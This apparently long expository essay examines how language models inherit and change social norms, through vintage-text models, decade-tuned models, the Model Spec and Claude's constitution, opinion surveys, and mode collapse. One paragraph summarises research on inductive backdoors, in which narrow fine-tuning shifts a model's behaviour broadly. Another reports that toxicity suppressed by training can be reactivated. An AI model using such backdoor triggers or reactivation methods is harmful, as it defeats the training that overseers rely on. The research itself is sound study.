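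To estimate how often prejudice appears unprompted, Kocur took openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model produced 2,577 continuations, and 320 of them (12.4%) mentioned such a group. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If the same proportion held for the rest, about 1% of all continuations would contain prejudice against a group. Because he read so few, the true figure could be from under 0.5% to about 3%.

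Kocur also gave five modern AI models a written definition of prejudice and had them judge 301 of the continuations. The strictest model labelled 39.9% of them prejudiced, and the most lenient labelled 6.3%. The measured amount of prejudice in a vintage model's output therefore depends heavily on the judge.

### Bestsellers by decade

A cheaper way to get a model that reproduces old views is fine-tuning, which means further training a finished modern model on a smaller set of texts. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) used BookPAGE, their collection of 593 popular novels, most of them from Publishers Weekly's bestseller lists. They divided the novels by decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each decade.

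One prompt was "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...". Each copy completed it 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the CEO's gender. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The remaining completions described a non-binary person or could not be classified.

| Decade of novels | Number of novels | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 64 | 8% (4 answers) | 60% |
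| 1960s | 76 | 4% (2) | 50% |
| 1970s | 89 | 8% (4) | 62% |
| 1980s | 96 | 4% (2) | 62% |
| 1990s | 97 | 12% (6) | 36% |
| 2000s | 92 | 12% (6) | 36% |
| 2010s | 79 | 22% (11) | 42% |

Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise the rise from 8% to 22% and suggest that the increase in the 1990s may reflect third-wave feminism. A rise is plausible, but the numbers are too small to support an explanation for any single decade. The increase in the 1990s is only four answers. Even the difference between the first and last decades, 4 answers against 11, would arise about 9% of the time if both copies were equally likely to name a woman.

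More answers would reduce the chance error but would not show where the answers come from. The researchers report that the term "CEO" does not occur in the 1950s novels. They see the fine-tuned model's ability to complete the prompt anyway as an advantage, but the model must then rely on its original, modern training for what a chief executive is. The 1950s figure therefore combines the gender roles in the novels with a concept of a company learned from modern text.

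The researchers think the novels matter more than the original model, because three different models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. All three made nurses women about 70% of the time. Their answers varied more for chief executives. Averaged over the seven decades, the share who were women was 10% for Llama, 22% for Mixtral and 26% for Gemini, a difference about as large as the one made by sixty years of novels.

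Another result is hard to accept as a picture of the 1950s. When the prompt concerned a mathematician, the copy trained on 1950s novels described a Black person in 28% of answers and a white person in 20%. By the 2010s, the share described as Black had fallen to 6%. Madhusudan and colleagues connect the fall to the neglect of Black scientists in contemporary fiction, but that does not explain why a model trained on 1950s bestsellers, most of them by white authors, would describe so many Black mathematicians. The study is better used to suggest questions about old novels, as Madhusudan and colleagues recommend, than to measure the norms of a decade.

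### Conversations with 1930

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, tested whether encountering the views of 1930 would weaken a common belief that people used to be more moral. The researchers recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI.

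They based the conversations on old opinion polls. From about 420 survey questions, they chose 12 that asked for a moral judgement and would have made sense before 1930, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. The 1936 Gallup question about working wives, to which most respondents had said no, became a sentence about "a married woman taking a paying job" when her husband could already support the household. The sentence had one blank for a verdict and another, after "because", for a reason. Participants guessed how their model would fill the blanks in four of these sentences. They had up to three attempts at each sentence and got a score after every attempt. They could also question the model freely.

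A model's answers vary, so the researchers sampled completions of each sentence many times in advance. They discarded those that were incoherent or too hard to guess and favoured the position the model took most often. Participants saw one fixed answer for each sentence, even where talkie had given conflicting ones.

Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". The present rating minus the past rating is negative when a participant believes that morals have declined.

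| | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Present minus past | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Share who thought people value morality less today than 100 years ago | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

The gap between past and present changed by 0.87 points in the talkie group and 0.08 in the other group. The difference of 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15) is a little over half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.56). The whole change came from participants thinking worse of the past, not better of the present.

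In free conversations, people asked talkie whether women were equal to men, whether all races were equal and whether homosexuality was permitted. They often objected that its answers supported equality in general but treated particular groups differently. That contradiction was common in writing of the period. The participants' objections are among the few published signs of what talkie says about women and minorities.

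Yakura and colleagues recognise that such questions focus on the subjects where past and present differ most. Someone who has just read a verdict against working wives may lower their rating of people's kindness in 1930 without learning anything about how kind people were. The new ratings are less nostalgic, but the experiment cannot show that they are more accurate. The participants also knew that their model came from 1930, and it differed from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as period. The researchers recommend the modern twin as a closer comparison for future work. They measured the effect only once, minutes after the conversation.

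Participants did not adopt the old norms. Those who talked to talkie were hardly more likely than the others to say they had reconsidered their own values (*d* = 0.12, which could be chance). But they knew that talkie reflected an earlier period. Users of a modern chatbot get no such warning when it repeats an old assumption, and this experiment did not test how people respond to that.

### Modern models that speak for the past

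Most people who want a Victorian opinion will ask an ordinary chatbot. Underwood and two researchers who later worked on *Chronologic* examined this approach in *Can language models represent the past without anachronism?* (2025). They found that neither giving a modern model examples of old prose nor fine-tuning it removed the anachronism. Readers who saw an imitation beside an authentic passage could tell them apart. These findings were mainly about style, so they are only indirect evidence that present-day moral norms had entered the answers.

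Spelling is an especially clear example of models following modern conventions even when told not to. Kocur began his prompts with a line introducing an excerpt from a 1905 Polish newspaper in the spelling of the time. Two modern models still used the ending that became standard in 1918 in 97% and 98% of the relevant words. When given four authentic passages without that ending, they used it in 45% and 77% of cases, compared with 3% for his largest vintage model. None of these models had preference training, so the modern ending must have come from the modern text they were trained on.

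Newer commercial models are much better at period style. For *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues also had models write freely as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s. An AI judge compared the content with authentic passages on a scale where a genuine answer averages 90, and a separate program estimated the date of the prose.

| Model | Score for fitting the context | Average error in apparent date |
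|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 79 years too late |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 28 years too late |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 7 years too late |
| GPT-6-Astra (2026) | 71.4 | 4 years too late |
| talkie-1930, chat version | 32.9 | 13 years too late |

Talkie does poorly at free writing, although it led when the researchers measured probabilities. It is a small model that often fails to follow complicated instructions, and training only on old text does not teach it to tell the 1850s from the 1920s. A high score for free writing shows only that a model can compose one suitable answer, perhaps after long reasoning, and not that it has learned how common different opinions were.

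The newest models still make mistakes, but of a different kind. Underwood and colleagues inspected the answers and noticed that the models exaggerate the differences between past and present social norms. Characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where real novelists would have written "you", and women become excessively pious. A request for a "Victorian" view tends to produce stiff remarks about propriety. The researchers did not count these exaggerations, but anyone who uses a chatbot to learn about old norms gets a present-day stereotype of the past, in which a norm that people once disputed can look universally accepted.

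More specific instructions help a model fit its answers to the historical context. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong historical settings, its score for fitting the context fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The model had evidently been using the details of place, date and occupation, which a question about "the Victorians" leaves out.

A modern model can also adopt an old outlook without being asked to. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century even on subjects unrelated to birds, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The bird names contained no information about telegraphs, so the model must have learned that association before the fine-tuning, which changed the period from which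 it answered by default.

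## How preference training and written rules change the norms

Betley and colleagues trained a model on old names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. Companies that build chatbots also use further training to change how a model answers, but they aim for present-day manners and opinions. They supply example answers and judgements of which answers are better, and some also publish long documents describing the behaviour they want. All of this material contains norms, and researchers disagree about what happens to the norms the model learned in pretraining.

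### From predictor to assistant

Many chatbots are trained with versions of a method that OpenAI tested on GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to thousands of requests. Training on such examples is called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now only from replies written by people trying to help. A model that might have continued the question "What is marriage?" with a sermon or a list of further exam questions will usually answer it after this stage.

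The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learned to give answers scores that reproduced these rankings. For each pair of answers, training lowers the quantity

−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer), where σ(*d*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

If 80% of judges prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. The score does not record whether the judges preferred the answer because it was accurate, because it was polite or because it matched their idea of a family.

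In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty with weight β keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. If training reached this goal exactly, the odds between two answers would become

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ β)

Suppose a model defines a family as a married couple with children three times as often as it gives a broader definition, and 80% of the judges prefer the broader one. With β = 1, training changes the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of the narrow definition to 4 to 3 in favour of the broader one. With β = 0.5, they become 16 to 3 in favour of the broader one. The new odds are calculated from the old ones, so in theory this training adjusts what the model inherited rather than starting afresh.

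An AI model can also do the judging. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model use written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then to choose the better of two answers. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article on OpenAI's first rulebook, quotes one such principle, which rules out choosing answers that are "toxic, racist, or sexist". The principle does not define these words, so the judging model applies the meanings it learned from its training text, and older usage can again influence which answers it chooses.

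### Who judges, and by what instructions

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened contractors partly by how well their ratings agreed with those of the company's own researchers. Most of the people they hired spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned a majority preference on many questions that divided them.

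The instructions also contained norms. Contractors were to prefer answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, treated people with kindness, and did not denigrate groups. One instruction countered American defaults: answers should not automatically take "football" to mean American football or "president" to mean the US president. A pretrained model might well make those assumptions because so much of its training text comes from the United States.

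Written rulebooks grew out of such instructions. In May 2024, OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In that draft, the company said it intended to use the document to guide researchers and the people who label training data. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly.

Some rules protect the developer. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is all right to read erotica with his wife. The model was supposed to reassure him that it is, but decline to write any because company policy prohibited sexually explicit output. OpenAI added that prohibiting content does not imply that the model supports the prohibition. A user who sees only the refusal may still take it for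 disapproval.

Developers also choose a model's tone, and can change it quickly. In headings in an August 2026 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to love humanity, be warm and use a particular text format. It removed most of this guidance ten weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected to OpenAI describing the removed passages as style guidance, since loving humanity is a value.

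### What the rulebooks ask for

The edition of 29 October 2026 arranges the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand human values to act well where their instructions do not cover a situation. Most individual rules remain defaults. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the August and October texts, each rule belongs to one of five levels:

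| Level | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, for example according to a user's age |
| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model |
| User | The person using it, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication from the context |

OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. But most people never ask for a different setting, so a rule that anyone can change may still govern most answers.

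The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec retains the rule that a model should approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can request a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. This limits flattery, but it also means that someone from a minority tradition has to name that tradition to get an answer from within it.

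The October 2025 text gives more detail on what OpenAI meant by objectivity. The model should describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance, but it should state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. Any such rule has to separate settled questions from disputed ones, and which questions count as settled changes over time, as with slavery, which was still disputed in American politics in 1850.

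Where opinions differ, the same text tells the model to allocate attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can favour different views. If the acceptance criterion were applied to the 1936 Gallup poll, an answer about working wives would mostly present the case against them. Applied today, it would give that case very little room. The criterion therefore makes a view's prominence depend on how many people currently hold it.

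In the same edition, OpenAI also warns that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The edition's worked examples are less consistent on this point. When a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the approved answer is an enthusiastic yes, and the rejected answer adds reflections on the nation's history and marginalised communities. The user wanted reassurance, which is a reason to leave out the criticism, but the approved answer also treats a national custom as needing no defence.

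Another passage says the model should give "proper cultural context" when it presents "less mainstream" traditions and institutions. In the example, which concerns the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, the approved answer explains why communities value it and mentions criticism based on human rights. OpenAI intends to be respectful, and the rejected answer, which recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts, is plainly dismissive. Still, the rule does not specify whose mainstream applies, and a jury trial might be the less familiar institution in Kandahar.

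The 2026 edition adds a default, under the value of care, that a model should follow the social and professional norms of the situation it is working in. If those norms allow several approaches that the user would probably want to compare, the model should briefly explain the main trade-offs. As 日本時事新聞 also reports, side effects that burden other people beyond what social norms allow require explicit permission. To follow these rules, the model must draw on its knowledge of norms, much of which comes from pretraining. A model asked to write a condolence letter must infer from the request which customs apply, and if the request gives no clue, it has to fall back on a default.

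Claude's constitution, the equivalent document from Anthropic, relies more on explanation than on levels of authority. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. It replaced an earlier list of separate principles in January 2026. The Decoder reports that the only rigid rules left are a few absolute prohibitions. Elsewhere, Anthropic wants Claude to use its judgement as "experienced senior professionals" do. The company thinks even a narrow rule can change a model's general understanding of itself. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even in unusual cases where that would not serve the person. The bird-name experiment somewhat supports this concern.

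The January text sets a default close to OpenAI's on politically contested questions. Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and usually keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, as professionals who serve the public tend to do. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust this default. Under one passage of the constitution, Claude should also act in ways that people with very different values could accept, be wary of reducing the world's diversity, and honour existing institutions and ways of life. These aims can conflict where an existing institution excludes some of the people who live under it.

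OpenAI expresses respect for differing values mainly by letting users choose. It states that its five values do not limit the human values a model should respect, and it leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. He also complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. If he is right, the examples offer little guidance on disputed norms, where hard cases matter most.

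OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The published texts are also incomplete. Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says that its public version may leave out details.

### Whose opinions the answers resemble

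Researchers can measure the result by putting opinion-poll questions to a model, recording the probability of each answer and comparing these probabilities with the answers of human groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models with 60 groups of Americans on nearly 1,500 Pew Research Center questions. The pretrained models gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderate politics and Protestant or Catholic beliefs. OpenAI's models with human-feedback training came closer to liberal, educated and wealthier people. Old people and widowed people were among the groups that the models represented poorly.

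That shift is hard to explain by the web text alone. It is consistent with the judges' opinions replacing those the model had inherited, and Santurkar and colleagues noted a resemblance to the contractors' demographics. However, they did not train the same model with different judges, so the instructions, the selection of contractors or the example answers could also have produced the change.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) extended the comparison to national surveys from many countries. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked the model to answer as a person from a particular country would, its answers moved towards that country's survey results but sometimes relied on stereotypes.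 Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. The study tested a finished model, so its results do not separate the effect of American text from that of American developers.

For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 and tracked the values the models expressed during training. Supervised fine-tuning generally established those values, and later preference training on commonly used data rarely changed them much. If both answers in a comparison express the same view of immigration, for example, choosing the clearer one gives the model no new information about which view to express. When the researchers used artificial comparisons between answers designed to differ in values, preference training could change the model's stance, and the outcome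 depended on the training algorithm even when the data stayed the same. The people who write example answers for fine-tuning may therefore influence a model's values more than the people who judge between answers, although the judges usually get more attention.

Pretraining also affects the reward model, because developers normally build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to warmth and community. The difference persisted when both received the same preference data, so two companies could use the same human judgments and still get different norms.

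### Helping a person with a bad reputation

Models from different developers also disagree about whether one should help someone who has behaved badly, a moral question that human societies answer in different ways. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of people who helped or refused to help somebody else. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the person in need, good or bad. The model then had to give the potential helper a good or bad reputation.

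Nearly all the models judged that helping a person in need who had a good reputation was good and refusing was bad, but they disagreed about how to judge either action when the person had a bad reputation. The table lists four norms that theorists of cooperation have studied, with the effects Pires and colleagues estimated for each. They simulated a population of 100 in which everyone used the same norm to judge the others and tended to copy the most successful behaviour. The last column gives the average level of cooperation, where 1 is the maximum.

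| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models mixed Image Score with Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed Image Score with Shunning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 2 followed no consistent rule towards people with a bad reputation. Nearly all the models' judgements also varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names in the story, and even more with the context.

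A person who asks different companies' chatbots whether a neighbour was right to refuse a known cheat may therefore get different verdicts. The norm depends on the model, but the evidence that it depends on the developer is weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed greatly although Anthropic made both with similar ethical goals, and four versions of Llama followed clearly different norms. Within most families, newer and larger models moved from Image Score towards Simple Standing, which takes more of the context into account. Differences between companies' models may therefore partly reflect size and ability rather than company policy. Pires and colleagues compared released models with one another, not with their pretrained versions, so the experiment does not show which stage of training produced the differences.

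The simulated results in the table also depend on everybody sharing the same opinion of each person. When people held private opinions, the norm of Llama 3.3 70B produced almost no cooperation, and norms near Image Score maintained cooperation better. Instructions also changed the models' judgements. Every model in that part of the study moved towards Image Score when told that its goal was to maximise cooperation, although Stern Judging and Simple Standing had done better under shared reputations.

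### A rule that overrode the record

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the images showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for US senators of the 1800s produced images of women and people of colour, although every senator of that century was a man and nearly all were white. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people within weeks of launching it.

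Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He wrote that someone who asks for a football player may want to see various kinds of people. The Verge attributed the mistake to a filter setting. Either way, the system applied a rule meant for unspecified cases to requests that specified a time and place.

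The rule had a sensible purpose, because image generators often depict a doctor or executive as a white man when the prompt specifies neither race nor gender. In historical pictures, however, it replaced a fact about who held power with a present-day view of who should be represented. It also concealed the old norm, since a picture of a diverse Senate in the 1800s would not show viewers that the real one excluded women. Gemini's case shows that a developer's correction can misrepresent the past as badly as an inherited bias can, although the case involved pictures rather than text and Google's account does not establish how much of the fault lay in training.

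### Are the inherited norms hidden or replaced?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) compared pretrained models with their assistant versions token by token. At most positions both versions gave the same token the highest probability, and the differences were mostly in style, such as opening phrases and safety warnings. This supports the view that later training mostly adds polite wording and leaves a model's norms unchanged, but it doesn't settle the question, because a norm can depend on a single word, and changing "he" to "she" after "the surgeon" affects only one token in a long story.

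Research suggests that preference training can suppress what a model has learned without removing it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used preference training to stop GPT-2, a small model, from producing toxic text. The components that promoted such text were still there, but the model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could make it toxic again with a simple adjustment. In indirect tests of stereotypes, models have also shown prejudices that they reject when asked directly. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because Claude was trained on human text, which is why its constitution uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom".

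The opposing view is that developers replace inherited norms with those of present-day professionals and firms. The survey results of Santurkar and colleagues are the best measured evidence for this view, since the opinions models expressed moved from those of one part of the American public towards those of another. Developers make the intention explicit in their rulebooks when they ask models to act as senior professionals would or to comply with professional norms. Underwood and colleagues' finding that recent models portray nineteenth-century women as excessively pious also fits this view.

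The evidence suggests that training replaces old norms in answers to direct questions about contested subjects. Judges see many such questions, developers write rules for them, and the answers have measurably changed. Judges have less reason to notice an old assumption when a request does not raise the norm, such as a request for a story about a nurse or a reference for a typist, and the evidence that the assumption survives is stronger in these cases. A model could therefore give a modern answer about working wives and still write stories in which the wife leaves her job.

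A norm that replaces another may itself be old. Both companies ask their models for a reticence that comes from older professions. OpenAI says it modelled its rule on scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse, and the sociologist Michael Schudson traced the comparable ideal of American journalists to the 1920s in *The Objectivity Norm in American Journalism* (2001). A newspaper of that decade could report both sides of a dispute about wives' wages while taking husbands' wages for granted.

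A cleaner test would measure the same model before and after preference training, using both direct questions and tasks that never mention the norm. Talkie would suit this test well because it combines an old corpus with a modern judge. However, Levine and colleagues did not report how the judge's ratings changed what talkie writes about a married woman who takes a job.

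## How many possible answers become one

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot for a short story about a couple with a new baby, and the mother gives up her job in 70% of the stories the model could write. If the model's output kept this proportion, about 300 people would get a story in which the couple make some other arrangement. Preference training and decoding can reduce that number to about two dozen, or to none, without anybody intending it.

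### How a majority grows

Temperature changes the probabilities that pretraining and later training have produced. For a possible continuation *y* and a temperature *T*,

*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1/*T*)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability towards the answers that were already more likely. At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and rescaling gives the majority framing a probability of about 84%.

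Preference training changes the probabilities earlier, according to the reward *r*(*y*) that the reward model gives each answer:

*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

This rule extends the one for changing the odds between two answers to any number of answers. β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the majority framing scores higher by β, its odds are multiplied by *e*, or about 2.72, and its probability rises from 70% to about 86%.

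The two effects compound because decoding starts from the tuned model's probabilities. The reward raises the odds from 2.3:1 to about 6.3:1, and a temperature of 0.5 then squares them to about 40:1.

| Step applied | Majority framing | Readers in 1,000 who get another framing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 300 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 84% | 155 |
| Reward advantage of one β | 86% | 136 |
| Both | 98% | 24 |
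| Temperature of zero | 100% | 0 |

These numbers are invented for illustration. Chat software also applies temperature to one token at a time, so the formula gives the exact share of whole stories only when a single word decides the framing.

Neither formula inherently favours old norms. If the judges preferred the minority framing by the same margin, its probability would rise from 30% to about 54%, and at temperature zero every reader would get it instead of the formerly dominant framing. Uniform answers can therefore come from an inherited norm or from one that the developers' judges put in its place.

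### Models that describe variety but do not produce it

Researchers call a severe loss of variety mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured it with simple tasks. They told GPT-4o to choose between two options, A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. The model chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected the answer. Across seven such tasks, more than 94% of the calls gave the same option.

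Requests for a random number also tended to produce one answer. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature does not fix this. On some tasks the odds between the top two options were over a million to one, which is a natural logarithm of more than 14. Temperature divides that logarithm. Odds of 70 to 30 have a logarithm of 0.85, so restoring them would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting OpenAI allowed was 2.

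Jang and colleagues then compared three small open models with their pretrained versions. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the output to match the requested proportions.

| Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Tuning made the error much larger on average, although the pretrained models were also imperfect and the tuned Llama came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split on one task. The reward formula cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral's tuning reportedly consisted of supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In OLMo 2, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, the error rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a last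 round of reinforcement learning. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not increase Qwen's error.

Researchers disagree about how much supervised fine-tuning contributes to the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises an experiment in which that stage preserved variety and preference training removed it. For 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, all the answers given after preference training had the same meaning. Most of those questions have a correct answer, so giving it every time may be an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were instead more varied than the texts they were supposed to match, and that additional fine-tuning could correct either too little or too much variety.

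The variety that disappears from GPT-4o's answers is still available in another form. Asked in a single call to describe the proportions instead of choosing an option, it was wrong by only 0.03 on average. That is not very impressive when the prompt has just stated the proportions, but Jang and colleagues also used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, where the model had to estimate American opinion itself. They compared two methods:

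- **One simulated respondent at a time.** The model answered as 100 people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and the researchers added up the answers. The error was 0.46.
- **One description.** The model estimated the percentage of Americans who would choose each option. The error was 0.22.

When the researchers repeated some of the simulated interviews 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. Although a real person might be that consistent, six demographic traits describe a large group of people whose members disagree with one another. GPT-4o in effect replaced each group with its supposed typical member.

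For social norms, this means a chatbot may accurately report that a fifth of the population rejects a custom and still follow the custom in every story it writes. Asking a model about a norm is therefore a poor test of what it will do by default.

### Why raters reward the familiar

People who judge a model's answers can strengthen an inherited pattern even when they have no opinion about the norm behind it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of mode collapse to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to find statements more believable when they are easy to process.

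To look for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal ratings for correctness. The more probable an answer was under a pretrained model, the more helpful people tended to find it. *Verbalized Sampling* expresses this as a reward with two parts:

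*r*(*y*) = true quality + α · log *p*(*y*)

A positive α means that raters reward typical text. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. But when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer, so part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

Putting this reward into the formula for preference training gives

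*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

If two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels out, leaving the temperature formula with *T* = 1/(1 + α/β). When α equals β, preference training has the same effect on these answers as halving the temperature. It raises the majority framing's share from 70% to 84% with the chatbot's temperature setting still at 1. If the chatbot also runs at a temperature of 0.5, that share reaches about 97%.

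Raters can often tell which of two explanations of a tax rule is better, but two stories about a new baby that reflect different norms may be equally well written. A slight preference for the more familiar story then decides which kind the model learns to write. Even a rater who firmly supports working mothers could contribute to this by choosing the story that reads more smoothly.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In the paper's illustration, five separate requests for a coffee joke all produce the same joke about coffee getting mugged, while a single request for five produces five different jokes. The reasoning is that the most typical reply to a request for a joke is one particular joke,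 but to a request for a range of jokes it is a varied list.

In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. It improved human ratings by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity. More capable models gained more from it. A user can also get rarer answers by asking only for those below a certain probability. Quality drops if the list of answers gets too long.

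The model writes the probabilities in such a list as text, so they can be wrong. On the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between verbalized sampling and their own request for a description, which still left an error of 0.22. The method also doesn't help a user who asks an ordinary question without suspecting that there are other answers.

### Why the surviving answer may be an ideal

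So far the likeliest answer has been the one that wins. But a model's pick can also differ from what the same model reports as the average, as Sivaprasad and colleagues argue in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the revised version of *Exploring Value Biases*. They asked models in separate conversations for the average amount of something, the ideal amount and a sample amount, and measured how far the sample had moved:

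shift = (average − sample) ÷ (average − ideal)

A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means it equals the ideal. If a model puts average television viewing at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2, a sample of 2.5 has a shift of about 0.67.

In a test of 36 everyday quantities, GPT-4's sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 24. The individual values make this result hard to accept. GPT-4 put average consumption at 2,400 calories a day and the ideal at 2,000, but its sample was 3.7. For daily phone checks, its sample was 3.6, against an average of 79. Of the 36 samples, 28 lay between 2.4 and 4.6, whatever the quantity.

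Most of the quantities are things people want less of, such as lies, parking tickets and minutes spent waiting on the phone, and most of the averages are above 3. A small number will therefore usually be on the same side of the average as the ideal by accident. Answering 3 to every question would have put 26 of the 36 answers on that side, two more than GPT-4 did. For television, GPT-4's sample was 3.25 hours, against an average of 3.36 and an ideal of 1.85, so it moved only 7% of the way from the average to the ideal.

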